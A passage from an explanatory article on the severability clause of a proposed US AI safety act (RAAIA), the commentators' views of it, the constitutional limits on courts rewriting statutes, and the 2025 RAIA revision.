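When a court finds part of a statute unconstitutional, it usually strikes only that part if the rest can work alone and Congress would have wanted it to. Many statutes include a short severability clause confirming this. The RAAIA's clause stated that even a brief interruption in enforcement "could allow for catastrophic harm". It directed courts to keep the rest of the act unless that would increase the danger, and to "amend" an invalid portion rather than strike it in a way that left the act ineffective.

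Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, said the clause declared "almost literally" that AI was too scary to follow the Constitution and that courts therefore could not strike down the law. Mowshowitz at first thought the clause looked bad too, but later decided it was good law. He pointed out that its protection for the rest of the act when one provision is struck down was weaker than usual, because a court could strike down more of the act if the remainder would do harm. He also liked the idea of judges repairing a faulty provision according to Congress's intent, though he acknowledged that the legal system does not normally allow this.

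Mittelsteadt's charge is wrong on the text, under which courts were to reduce risks only "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution". But the provision he noticed is strange. Congress cannot give courts its job of writing laws, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to rewrite statutes to make them constitutional, partly because legislators could then pass sweeping laws and leave judges to work out the lawful version.

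Courts sometimes save a law by interpreting it narrowly. In the 1971 ruling on imported pictures, the justices read deadlines into a customs law that had none. A judge might similarly have read a firm deadline into the RAAIA's permit process, citing the severability clause as evidence that Congress would approve. Setting passing marks for the agency's rubrics would have been harder to justify, because nothing in the bill indicated what they should be.

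### The 2025 revision

Green-Lowe described the RAIA as a "more Republican-friendly scheme" that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. The RAIA still let the agency update technical thresholds, including the definition of a high-performance chip, by regulation through the ordinary public comment process. The Center for AI Policy's announcement of the RAIA does not mention review by Congress or the courts, so it does not show whether the 20% clause or the special standard for judges survived.
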